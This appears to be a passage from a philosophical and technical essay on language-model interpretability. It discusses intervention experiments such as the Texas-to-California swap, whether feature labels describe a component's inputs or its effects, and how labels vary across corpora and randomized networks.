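The product h·d₁ measures how much of h lies along the old direction. The swap removes that amount and adds k times as much along the new direction, leaving the rest of h unchanged. Neither formula requires a source input, but the researcher needs to know which directions to use. A large change can also put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. Patching is less likely to do this, because it inserts a value that the component actually produces for some input.

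### From Austin to Sacramento

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used interventions to test a chain of labels. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

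To look for the intermediate step, the team built a substitute for part of the model. Language models like this one alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the substitute, a cross-layer transcoder. This is an auxiliary network trained to reproduce the outputs of the neuron layers with only a few components active at a time. It approximates a step in the model's calculation, whereas a sparse autoencoder re-describes one of the model's states. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million components.

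Replacing the neuron layers with the transcoder gives a substitute model whose parts are easier to label, but which only roughly matches the original. In a test on a smaller model, the best substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the prompts, after the researchers had excluded the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, they therefore add back the transcoder's errors and copy the attention patterns from the original. The outputs then match exactly on that prompt, although the two models may still reach them by different mechanisms.

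Lindsey and colleagues traced which of the substitute's components contributed to "Austin" and sorted them by hand into groups with labels such as "Dallas", "capital", "Texas" and "say a capital". The "Dallas" group strengthened the "Texas" group, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". There was also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use both this and the two-step route.

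All of this described the substitute model, and the team treated it as a hypothesis about the original. They finalized their labels and groups before measuring any intervention's effect. Then they inhibited one group at a time by setting its components to a negative multiple of their usual values, which is a stronger change than ablation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

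For the main test, the researchers repeated the analysis on a prompt about Oakland and found a group that they labelled "California". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" group. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt was still about Dallas. They also tried other replacements, and some that were not US states needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

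The "Texas" components belong to the transcoder, not to Claude 3.5 Haiku. To intervene, the researchers altered the components' activations, calculated the transcoder's resulting output, and inserted it into the original model, which then produced the answer. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this makes the test partly independent of the transcoder. If the transcoder misrepresented the original model, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. They add that some dependence remains, because the altered components are still the transcoder's.

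The method limits the test in two other ways. Lindsey and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed during the intervention, so they could not see any effect of the model attending to different tokens. The way they applied the change also guaranteed that some of the effects on other components would agree with the prediction. They therefore give most weight to the model's output.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network with known workings that performs a calculation in several steps. The transcoder replaces these with a sum of single steps that gives the same outputs. Such an error would be more likely to hide a "Texas" step than to invent one, but it makes the tracing unreliable for estimating how much of the answer comes from the shortcut.

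Zahedi and colleagues produced the same change in the answer without a substitute model. They used Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model from Google. Their directions came from the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer and each vocabulary token, the lens gives a direction that tends to make the model produce that token, immediately or later. It computes this direction by averaging the effects of small changes over many texts.

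Zahedi and colleagues replaced the "Texas" direction with the "California" direction at the token "Dallas", and the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". They tried such swaps on 40 pairs of US prompts, using only questions that the model normally answered correctly. At layer 21 of 34, the swap produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, and random changes never did.

The same swap at the last token of the prompt produced the new capital at most 8% of the time, although "Texas" was readable there too. On the Dallas prompt, the model output "California" instead. Someone who only read the activations would have given both positions the same label, but the intervention showed that the model computes the capital from its activations at "Dallas".

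### The invariance argument

The answer "Sacramento" is good evidence that something inside the model functions as the label "Texas" suggests. It is much less clear that the answer could be evidence about Texas itself, the state where Dallas is.

The output M[c ← v](b) depends on the network's weights, the base input and the change the researcher makes. If the new value comes from a source input, the weights and that input determine it. The network's history and surroundings affect the calculation only through the weights and inputs. If the model's words are sampled at random, the same is true of the probabilities used for sampling.

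So if Claude 3.5 Haiku has a duplicate on Twin Earth, trained on text about a Twin Texas, the same swap will make the duplicate answer "Sacramento". A third copy that was never trained, and whose weights a random number generator produced by chance, would also give that answer.

The argument has four steps:

1. The weights, the inputs and the change made determine the result of an intervention.
2. Two networks with the same weights therefore give the same result under every such intervention, whatever their history or surroundings.
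3. Suppose that two descriptions of a component's content differ only in what they say about its environment, such as "it represents Texas" and "it represents Twin Texas". The first could then be true of one network and the second true of its duplicate.
4. Every intervention would give the same result whichever description was true, so no intervention can decide between them.

This does not show that the component lacks broad content, and whether it supports individualism is a separate question. Researchers can still learn a lot from interventions. For example, they could test whether the "Texas" group is really a "say Austin" group by activating it while the model answers a question about the largest city in another state. A "Texas" group should push the model towards "Houston", whereas a "say Austin" group would push it towards "Austin".

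When an experiment fails to separate two descriptions, a better experiment often will. For example, Williams and colleagues cite an argument that iterative null space projection, an established method that deletes the directions from which a simple classifier can read off a property, cannot distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from other content that happens to accompany it. A researcher who needs to separate the two can choose a different method. But no way of altering the network will separate Texas from Twin Texas.

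Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available interactions with a model cannot tell apart. They compare the situation to having two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. The two models are more like filings that are physically identical, including in their magnetism, and can be told apart only by looking up which mine the iron in each came from.

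The argument requires the inputs to be the same. If the model can search the web, it might receive different pages on Twin Earth and give a different answer. But those pages would be part of its input, and the model on Earth would give the same answer if it received them. The argument does not cover a network trained on different text, because that training can change the weights.

### The geography in the design

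The best objection to this argument is that it leaves out how Lindsey and colleagues chose the intervention and judged its result. They chose Oakland because it is in California, and they counted "Sacramento" as a success because it is California's capital. Someone who knew no American geography could have changed the same numbers and got the same word, but would have had no reason to pick those numbers and would not have known that the word was significant. So, as a test of the label "Texas", the experiment seems to depend on facts about the real Texas.

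Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" shows which components handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt shows where the model stores the language. The researcher has to know that the landmarks are in different cities to design the first test, and that the two sentences mean the same thing to design the second. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes this as normal in the field, with an external analyst selecting the interventions and interpreting the results.

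The scores also seem to depend on the world outside the model. If California moved its capital to Los Angeles tomorrow, the altered model would still answer "Sacramento", but a researcher checking for the capital of California would have to count that as a failure. The 92% success rate on Gemma could fall without any change to the network.

The reply is to separate the network's output from the answer key. Before the experiment, the researchers can list each prompt, the exact change to make, and the string that will count as a success. For the Gemma experiment, this list would be 40 lines long. Someone who had never heard of the United States could then run the tests, compare the strings and get 92%. If California moved its capital, the researchers might change the key, but the network would still produce the same strings.

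This answers the objection as far as the invariance argument is concerned. The experimenters' knowledge explains why they chose these 40 tests out of countless possible ones, but it doesn't affect the result once they have chosen.

The list omits some of what the researchers knew, including the rule that produced it. Nothing in the 40 lines explains why "Oakland" goes with "Sacramento", so a person who had only the list could not add another line.

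The list also replaces correct answers with expected ones. The researchers took "Dallas" to mean the city in Texas and expected "Austin", but there is also a Dallas in Oregon, whose capital is Salem. A list of strings records the expected answer, but not which city the researchers meant or whether the answer is true of it. It also omits that "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" occur together so often in the training text because people wrote much of that text about real places.

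As in the bridge case, explaining why the model is right may require this information. But researchers can learn it from atlases and the history of the training text, without altering the network. The claim that a component represents Texas therefore draws on two kinds of evidence. The swap shows that the model uses the component as a link between "Dallas" and "Austin", and our knowledge of the world outside the model gives us a reason to call that link "Texas".

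## Checking the label against the component's effects

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced how components contributed to the answer "Austin" before intervening on them to change it to "Sacramento". Most labels are assigned without such tracing, based on examples that activate the component. Those examples do not show how the rest of the network uses it.

Researchers distinguish information that a network encodes from information that it uses. Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019, many researchers trained classifiers to read properties such as sentence length or syntactic category from a layer's activations. A classifier that succeeds shows that the layer encodes the property, but the network might not use it. For example, if we can read a sentence's length from a model's activations, but changing the encoded length doesn't change how the model translates the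 sentence, then the model encodes the length without using it for that translation.

A label can also mislead when the model does use the component. Developers train language models to predict the next token, so a component that responds to one word may make a different word more likely to come next. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) describes a component of a Gemma 2 model that is strongly active on tokens like "primary". Steering with it had no meaningful effect until the researchers increased the strength, which made the model repeat the word "school", as if continuing from "primary". The label "primary" would be a poor description of this component's effects, even though it fits the inputs that activate it.

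### Neurons chosen by their labels

To find out whether a model uses a concept, a researcher needs a task that depends on it, like the "year after" prompt Huang and colleagues used to illustrate patching. For the experiment itself, they went back to OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL and picked six common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, that together covered about 80,000 labels. They wrote two tasks for each concept. The number tasks were converting miles to kilometres and saying whether one year came before or after another. One of the location tasks was naming a country's capital.

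The researchers used only prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. For each task, they formed 256 random pairs of a base input b and a source input s. They then patched a set of neurons C from source to base and calculated the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (number of pairs for which M[C ← a(s)](b) = M(s)) / (number of pairs)

Here a(s) stands for the values of all the neurons in C on the source input. If patching makes the model give the source's answer in 64 of the 256 pairs, the IIA is 0.25.

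Huang and colleagues used the labels to choose the neurons in C. They ranked neurons by how confidently OpenAI's method assigned them the concept, then patched the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to all of them. For comparison, they also chose neurons at random. Finally, they ranked neurons without using the labels, by how closely each neuron's activation followed the concept's tokens in the test prompts.

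On most tasks, neurons chosen by label did about as well as neurons chosen at random, so the labels would usually not have helped someone find the right neurons to edit. Numbers were the exception, but even there choosing by label did far worse than ranking by activation.

Ranking the neurons by activation, however, found ones with large effects, even though the ranking used only what the neurons respond to. In the first layer, the top 20% accounted for 80% of the total effect. A neuron's activity was therefore a decent guide to its role. The labels probably failed in large part because they described that activity badly, as the audit of their precision and recall had already shown. The ranking did have an advantage, because the researchers calculated it on the same prompts they used for the test.

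The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's answer, so neurons may have been the wrong thing to label. In the bridge study, however, altering a single autoencoder direction had an obvious effect.

### Labels written from outputs

If labels written from a component's inputs describe its effects badly, one remedy is to write them from its outputs. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches on about 12,000 components. These were 4,160 autoencoder directions from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, plus 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

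They compared three ways of writing a label. One was the usual method of showing a language model the activating examples. Another, vocabulary projection, needs no text at all. It takes the component's direction v and applies the same final step that the model uses to turn its activations into a score for every token:

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is a rescaling step and W is the matrix that produces the scores, so each entry of w is how strongly the direction promotes or suppresses a given token. GPT-4o mini then wrote a label from the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

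The remaining method, token change, intervenes on the component. The researchers ran the model on 32 random passages, forced the component to a high value, and averaged the change in each token's score. GPT-4o mini wrote the label from the tokens whose scores changed most.

Every label then went through two tests. For the input test, another model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not. The label passed if the component's average activation was higher on the first five. The prompt asked for the second five to be unrelated to the label, so a label that was somewhat too broad could still pass. If the component did not activate on any of the ten sentences, the label failed.

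For the output test, the researchers steered with the component at two positive and two negative strengths while the model continued three openings: "I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:". This gave twelve short texts. They made two more sets of twelve in the same way, using two other components chosen at random. A judge, again GPT-4o mini, read the label and all three sets and had to pick the set that matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

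In one published example, the label is "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". With the component turned up, the model wrote about an opioid epidemic, a migration crisis, flies in restaurants and worms in a barn. With the component turned down, it wrote about films and prices. Half of the texts in each set may therefore give the judge little evidence, which is one reason not to expect scores near 100%.

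The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the output test. The residual stream is the running list of activations that each layer reads from and adds to.

| Components | Activating examples | Vocabulary projection | Token change | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, neuron layers | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 49.9 |
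| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neuron layers | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, single neurons | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 44.6 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| GPT-2 small, neuron layers | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 40.9 |

Output-based labels never lead by more than nine points on this test, and labels from activating examples beat one output-based method, vocabulary projection, in three of the seven rows. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' conclusion that output-based labels win across all models is therefore a little too strong. On the input test, the usual method of labeling from activating examples scored higher every time, often by a much larger margin. Its lead over the better of the two output-based methods ranged from 6.5 points (56.6 against 50.1, on Gemma's residual stream) to more than 33 (39.7 against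 6.3, on GPT-2's neuron layers).

As a rough model of the scores, suppose that a share k of labels let the judge identify the right set with certainty, and that for the rest the judge guesses at random among the three sets. The score is then s = k + (1 − k)/3, which gives k = (3s − 1)/2. For Gemma's residual stream, k is about 24% for labels from activating examples, 35% for vocabulary projection and 50% for the best combination. For Llama's residual stream, k is 58% for labels from activating examples. Labels written from inputs are therefore often informative about effects, but how often varies greatly with the model and the part of it being labeled.

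On Gemma's residual stream, labels written from all three kinds of evidence passed the input test 66.6% of the time, about ten points above the best single method on that test, and the output test 64.9% of the time, about eight points above the best single method there. For the single neurons, however, no combination beat vocabulary projection on the output test.

### A component for business and war

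One component in the study shows why a combined label can do better. It is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but when the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about war.

The label "business competition" should pass the input test, since sentences about rival firms activate the component. On the output test, the judge would look for business in the steered texts, find war, and probably have to guess. The label "war" should do well on the output test but may fail the input test, because a sentence about a siege need not activate the component. To pass both tests, a label has to combine the two ideas, for example "makes talk of war more likely in text about competition".

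The joint label also explains why the component is useful. English has phrases such as "trade wars", "bidding wars" and "culture wars". When a news story has described three rival offers for a company and reaches the words "analysts expected a bidding", a component that responds to commerce and promotes "war" helps the model predict the next word. A component that responded only to war would not help here. Steering from a neutral opening such as "I think" hides this use, because it produces the component's effect without the context in which the effect makes sense.

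Components whose input-based and output-based labels differ seem to be common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 autoencoder directions from Gemma 2, using labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases, and in 23% the output-based label was a more general version of the input-based one. In another 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war, and in 13% they had no clear relation. Since the labels had passed both tests, careless labelling is unlikely to explain most of the differences.

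### Newer labels and harder tests

In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model agent labels each component with three descriptions, covering what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are connected. The paper's schematic example is a component that is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely".

To score the description of the effects, they amplify the component, record which tokens' scores go up and down, and calculate

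score = (total rise of tokens the label covers − total fall of tokens it wrongly covers) / (total rise of all tokens)

Suppose that amplification raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and an unrelated token by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 3. The label "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 0.83. The broader label "words for an animal's temperament" also covers "fierce", whose decrease is subtracted as a penalty, so it scores (5 − 3)/6, or 0.33. The penalty makes it harder for a vague label to score well.

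On 100 components of Gemma 2 2B, the agent's labels scored 66.7% on this measure, compared with 27.8% for the 2025 token-change method. Part of the gap may come from the fact that the agent receives its score and can revise the label for up to ten rounds, while token change gets one attempt. The agent also used about 758,000 tokens per component, more than 150 times as many as token change.

The study's most useful finding is that inputs and effects had different meanings in 70.7% of the components for which the agent had found reliable descriptions of both. Liu and colleagues and the hand comparison of 2025 used different categories, so their figures are not directly comparable, but in both studies a single word fit both the inputs and the effects in only a minority of cases.

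A label that has passed a steering test may still hold only at the strength tested. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a component of the small open model Qwen3-1.7B whose activating examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning a statement by the model that it is only an AI. Without steering, the model produced such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When the component was turned up by about a third of the usual length of the activation vector, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. At twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared, although the label would lead one to expect more of them.

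Many of the philosophical answers were partly incoherent, which makes the Qwen result less clear. A similar component in a Gemma model produced a clearer switch, from disclaimers to a collective "we". The researchers then screened 50 components of a Qwen model for other coherent switches and found none, because the text had already degenerated at the strengths where the style changed. The effect therefore occurs in at least one case, but nobody knows how common it is.

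The same paper reports a more surprising case, in which suppressing three components together had an effect that their labels gave no reason to expect. The model could still write recipes and explain how to change a tyre when any one of the components labelled "AI self-disclaimer", "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos" was suppressed, but suppressing all three produced instructions with placeholders instead of ingredients and tools. A strict detector flagged 7 of the 72 texts produced this way, compared with 6 of 2,400 after random changes that distorted the activations by the same amount.

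Context can matter as well as strength. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) considers a component that links gender with profession. A developer might suppress it to reduce bias. But the component could have a different function in texts where the usual correlation between gender and profession does not hold, and the intervention might then fail.

Some researchers leave the labels as they are and choose better components. The 2025 work on "primary" found that components with a strong, coherent effect on the output steer better than those that only respond well to their inputs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) improved on that selection with a measure based on changes in the model's token confidence. Others use labels to grade autoencoders. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), a language model judges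 whether steering moves the text towards the concept in a component's automatically written label. A low grade may mean that the autoencoder found a useless direction or that the labeller misdescribed a useful one.

Current labels can predict steering effects fairly well if researchers write them from evidence about outputs. A label written only from activating examples is better treated as a guess about those effects.

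### What an output-based label is about

There is more reason to think that an output-based label describes a component's causal role, meaning what the component contributes to the model's behaviour. Vocabulary projection doesn't even depend on a corpus, since it uses only the network's weights, but the resulting label may still involve the outside world.

Turning a list of tokens into a description reintroduces knowledge of the world. For one direction in Gemma 2, GPT-4o mini was given a list of tokens and instructed to find a common theme and ignore the noise. It wrote that the direction concerned birdwatching, including "recording bird species in their natural habitats", drawing on what it had learned about birds and the people who watch them.

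The label "war" is also ambiguous, because a component that promotes the phrase "bidding war" may be promoting the word rather than the subject of armed conflict. Researchers could check whether amplifying the component also promotes "army", "siege" and the words for war in other languages. If it does, the component relates to more than a single English word. This evidence would still consist of tokens, as the activating examples did. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that their output-based methods can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express, so they may struggle with a component that tracks something such as a token's position in the text.

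Another question is whether a component's content depends on what activates it, what it affects, or both. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a definition from Freiesleben under which part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept occurs in the input and manipulating it changes the role of that same concept in the model's prediction. As they apply it, the concept must appear in both the input and the effect, so the business component represents neither business nor war. Most of the components that Liu and colleagues described reliably would fail for the same reason.

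Williams and colleagues adopt a more permissive definition, under which the behaviour a component drives need not mention the thing it carries information about. A smoke alarm, for example, carries information about smoke and makes a noise. Similarly, the component could represent commercial rivalry, with "war" as the appropriate response to it in English prose. This definition seems better for a system whose task is to predict what comes next, since that is usually something new. It also means that an output-based label may describe what a component does without describing what it represents.

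### When a label fails

If steering a component produces a different effect from the one its label predicts, the result counts against the label as a description of the component's effects. Researchers can replace the label, restrict it to the component's inputs, or limit it to certain contexts and steering strengths. Ronge and colleagues give a simple example of a label that needs replacing. A component of Llama 3.1 labeled "references to coffee" responds to the token "coff", so it is also active on mentions of coffins.

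Such cases do not show that components never represent coffee or bridges, or that their real content is something narrow inside the network. The coffee case replaces a distal label with a proximal one because "coff" also covers coffins, which is a fact about this component and not about components in general. In the business case, the better label mentions competition and war, so it is no less about the world than the label it replaces.

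The invariance argument implies that no result of this kind could support the larger conclusion. If a failure were evidence for narrow content, then a success should be evidence for broad content, and the argument rules that out.

Steering also cannot show whether a broad label or its narrow counterpart is correct. For "Golden Gate Bridge", the narrow counterpart might be "the bridge, whichever it is, that fits these descriptions". If either label is correct, steering should make the model talk about a famous red bridge. If the model had talked about something unrelated, both labels would have been wrong.

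## Changing the corpus or the network

Steering changes a component's value and leaves the rest of the network alone. Researchers can instead change the text they show the component, as a team at Google did in 2021, or keep the text and change the network, as a team at the University of Bristol did in 2025. Their results make labels seem to come from outside the network, but it may not follow that the content of the network's states does too.

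### One network, four corpora

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They used 768 activations from BERT's final layer to summarize each of 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 items from Wikipedia at large, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

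The team picked 25 neurons at random and found the ten sentences in a corpus that activated each one most. They did the same for 33 random directions in the 768-dimensional space, and drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two people read each set and noted any pattern, meaning a property that at least three of the ten sentences shared. The readers knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they had been chosen for high activation or drawn at random.

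Neuron 221 responded most strongly to a different kind of text in each corpus. On Quora, it was most active on questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. In the Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber. In the novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have had an obvious label for the neuron, but that label would have been little use on the other two.

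Other neurons behaved similarly. Both readers found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the chance sets. Across the four corpora, the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, after merging descriptions that meant the same thing. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets.

The samples are small. The 80% is 20 of 25 sets, about six per corpus, so it is unclear how many neurons the readers saw on all four. The readers also differed in how easily they saw patterns, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction, which may have affected the average of 2.5. But the gap between 80% and 14% is too wide to explain by readers seeing patterns too easily, and they did not know which sets were which. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that coherent patterns are weak evidence for any particular account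 of how a network represents things, because random directions produce them about as often as neurons do.

### Why a random direction looks meaningful

For a sentence with activations x, the activation along a direction v is

a(x) = x · v

Let T(C) be the ten sentences in corpus C for which a(x) is highest. Changing the corpus changes T(C) but not v. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that BERT places the corpora in largely separate regions of the space, so a simple classifier can tell them apart. The top ten Quora questions therefore come from the edge of the Quora region that lies furthest along v. BERT also places similar sentences near one another, so the questions at that edge tend to share a topic, even if v has no particular connection to that topic.

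Suppose a neuron's activation is about 3 on song questions and 1 on other Quora questions, but 5 on dated Wikipedia sentences and 3 on the rest of Wikipedia. The label "song meanings" fits the Quora results, but an ordinary Wikipedia sentence activates the neuron as much as a song question does. If we pooled the two corpora, the song questions would drop out of the top ten activations. Real neurons also have different activation ranges on different corpora. When the team compared corpora in pairs, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time.

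Some patterns held in all four corpora. The team sorted each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a token rose or fell steadily from group to group. Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, two of which are steady, so chance would produce a steady trend in one corpus about 1.7% of the time, and in all four about once in 13 million. The team found steady trends in all four corpora for 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a token. The tokens with the most such trends included "can", "is" and "are". BERT's neurons therefore have some stable relations to words, but reading a neuron's top ten sentences is a poor way to find them.

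The problem persists with newer models and automatic labels. In the study of label scores mentioned earlier, van der Ben and colleagues also labelled the same autoencoder directions on four corpora: the Pile (a large mixed collection), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and computer code. The table gives shortened versions of some of their published labels for two small open models.

| Component | The Pile | C4 | Wikipedia | Code |
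|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7223, Pythia-160M | Bacteria that cause infections | Diseases, viruses, bacteria | Diseases and medical conditions | Computer viruses |
| 63699, Apertus-8B | Headings and introductions | Physical properties of objects | Attributed statements or beliefs | Assembly language |
| 4081, Apertus-8B | Titles and opening sentences | The end of a phrase | Passive constructions with "by" | Assembly language |

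Some of this variation is inevitable, since every excerpt in a corpus of code is related to code. It is more worrying that the labels for component 63699 all had fairly good simulation scores on their own corpora, between 0.68 and 0.82, because nobody using a single corpus would have noticed a problem.

The labels also differed more between corpora than between repeated samples from one corpus. On a measure of similarity in meaning, labels for the same component averaged 0.84 and 0.82 across corpora on the two models, compared with 0.89 and 0.88 across samples. Labels can score high on this measure without sharing an obvious concept, as the four labels for component 4081 did with an average of 0.81. Van der Ben and colleagues warn that a component may be specialised for one kind of text, in which case a different result on another corpus would not be an error. They doubt that this explains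 all the differences, because scores were unstable even between the Pile and C4, two general collections.

### One corpus, randomised networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues kept the corpus the same and changed the network. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each. A model's embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens before any other processing.

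| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Initial | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Randomised | Random | Random |
| Randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Control | New random numbers each time a token occurs | Trained |

In the two randomised versions, the random weights had the same average and spread as the trained weights they replaced. None of the three untrained or randomised versions could do anything useful with language. The control kept the trained weights but scrambled the input, so that a word such as "dog" had a different embedding every time it appeared.

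For each version, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on activations from several layers, using 100 million tokens of web text. They sampled 100 components from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. Because each version had its own autoencoders, a component in the trained network has no counterpart in a randomised one, and only the overall scores are comparable.

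The labels from the untrained and randomised networks scored about as well as those from the trained network in many settings, while the control's labels scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. The control's low scores show that the scoring can detect a bad label. Unlike the control, the randomised networks have a consistent embedding for each token, and this was apparently enough for labels to score well.

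Heap and colleagues suggest one reason why random weights do so little damage. Suppose that the input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any matrix of weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but the amounts z are the same, so the result is still a sum of a few directions. An autoencoder may therefore recover structure that was already in the text. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, and in toy experiments random networks seemed to add sparse structure of their own. The researchers leave open which effect matters more.

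The components did differ in one respect, which the label scores missed. Let pₜ be the share of a component's total activation, over its activating examples, that falls on token t. The spread of its activity over tokens is the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A component that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the randomised ones, where components in late layers were still active on only one or a few tokens. Some components in the trained networks had high entropy and a label that scored well, so they responded to many different words with something in common. In the randomised networks, labels tended to score worse the more tokens a component responded to.

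In the published examples, one component of the trained 6.9-billion-weight model was active on "Development" and "Authority" in text about economic development, and its label was about economics and business. A component from a fully randomised version of the model was active on "Stark" in the names of a town's orchestra (Starkville), a company (Stark Raving Solutions) and a Marvel character (Tony Stark). Its label described "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", although the component was responding to the string of letters.

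### Replies and other random controls

When the paper first appeared, interpretability researchers argued about it in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One participant pointed out that components tied to a single token are the easiest to label, since "activates on this token" is a simple rule for a language model to apply. The thread also quotes a 2023 test in which Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. The autoencoder found many single-token components, but the researchers could make little sense of the others and concluded that training adds structure beyond the distribution of tokens.

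The entropy results support this reply, and Heap and colleagues accept much of it. They claim only that high average scores don't prove that autoencoders find anything of interest in trained networks. Randomised networks also don't match trained ones on every task. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work on models that read chess transcripts, where autoencoders recovered far more about the board from trained networks than from randomised ones. However, a simple classifier could still read castling rights from a randomly initialised network with a score of 0.89, because those rights correlate with the move number and the notation of the transcript.

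Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) kept the network and the corpus unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed its directions at random values and trained everything else. Labels from these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The trained parts may explain some of that success, since they can still adjust when each direction is active. The difference between random and learned directions was much clearer in an intervention experiment that the survey also cites, where researchers tried to control a known circuit by editing a few components and did markedly worse with random directions.

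### Dependence of evidence and dependence of content

Neuron 221 stayed the same while its label changed from song meanings to dated events. This might suggest that what the neuron represents depends on its surroundings, as Putnam thought the meaning of "water" does. Heap and colleagues' results seem to support this idea too, since replacing the network's weights made little difference to how well the labels scored.

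This reasoning confuses two ways in which a label can depend on something outside the network. In the first, the label depends on what evidence the labeller has seen. For example, someone who tests a smoke alarm only in a kitchen may report that it detects burnt toast, while someone who tests it only in a bathroom may report that it detects steam. The alarm works the same way in both rooms, but the testers have seen different parts of its behaviour.

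Suppose another company makes an identical device and sells it to sauna owners to tell them when there is enough steam. We might say that the household alarm represents smoke and the sauna device represents steam, although they are the same inside. If so, what a device represents also depends on something outside the device. We could not find out whether this view is right by testing the household alarm in more rooms, because the disagreement is not about when the alarm goes off.

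A neuron's label depends on the network and on the corpus that the labeller uses. Narrow content depends only on the network, while broad content also depends on the network's environment and history. Bolukbasi and colleagues changed the corpus but kept the network, its environment and its history fixed, since BERT had the same training whether it was processing Quora questions or novels. The narrow and broad views of content therefore both imply that neuron 221's content, if it had any, stayed the same while its label changed, so the result supports neither view.

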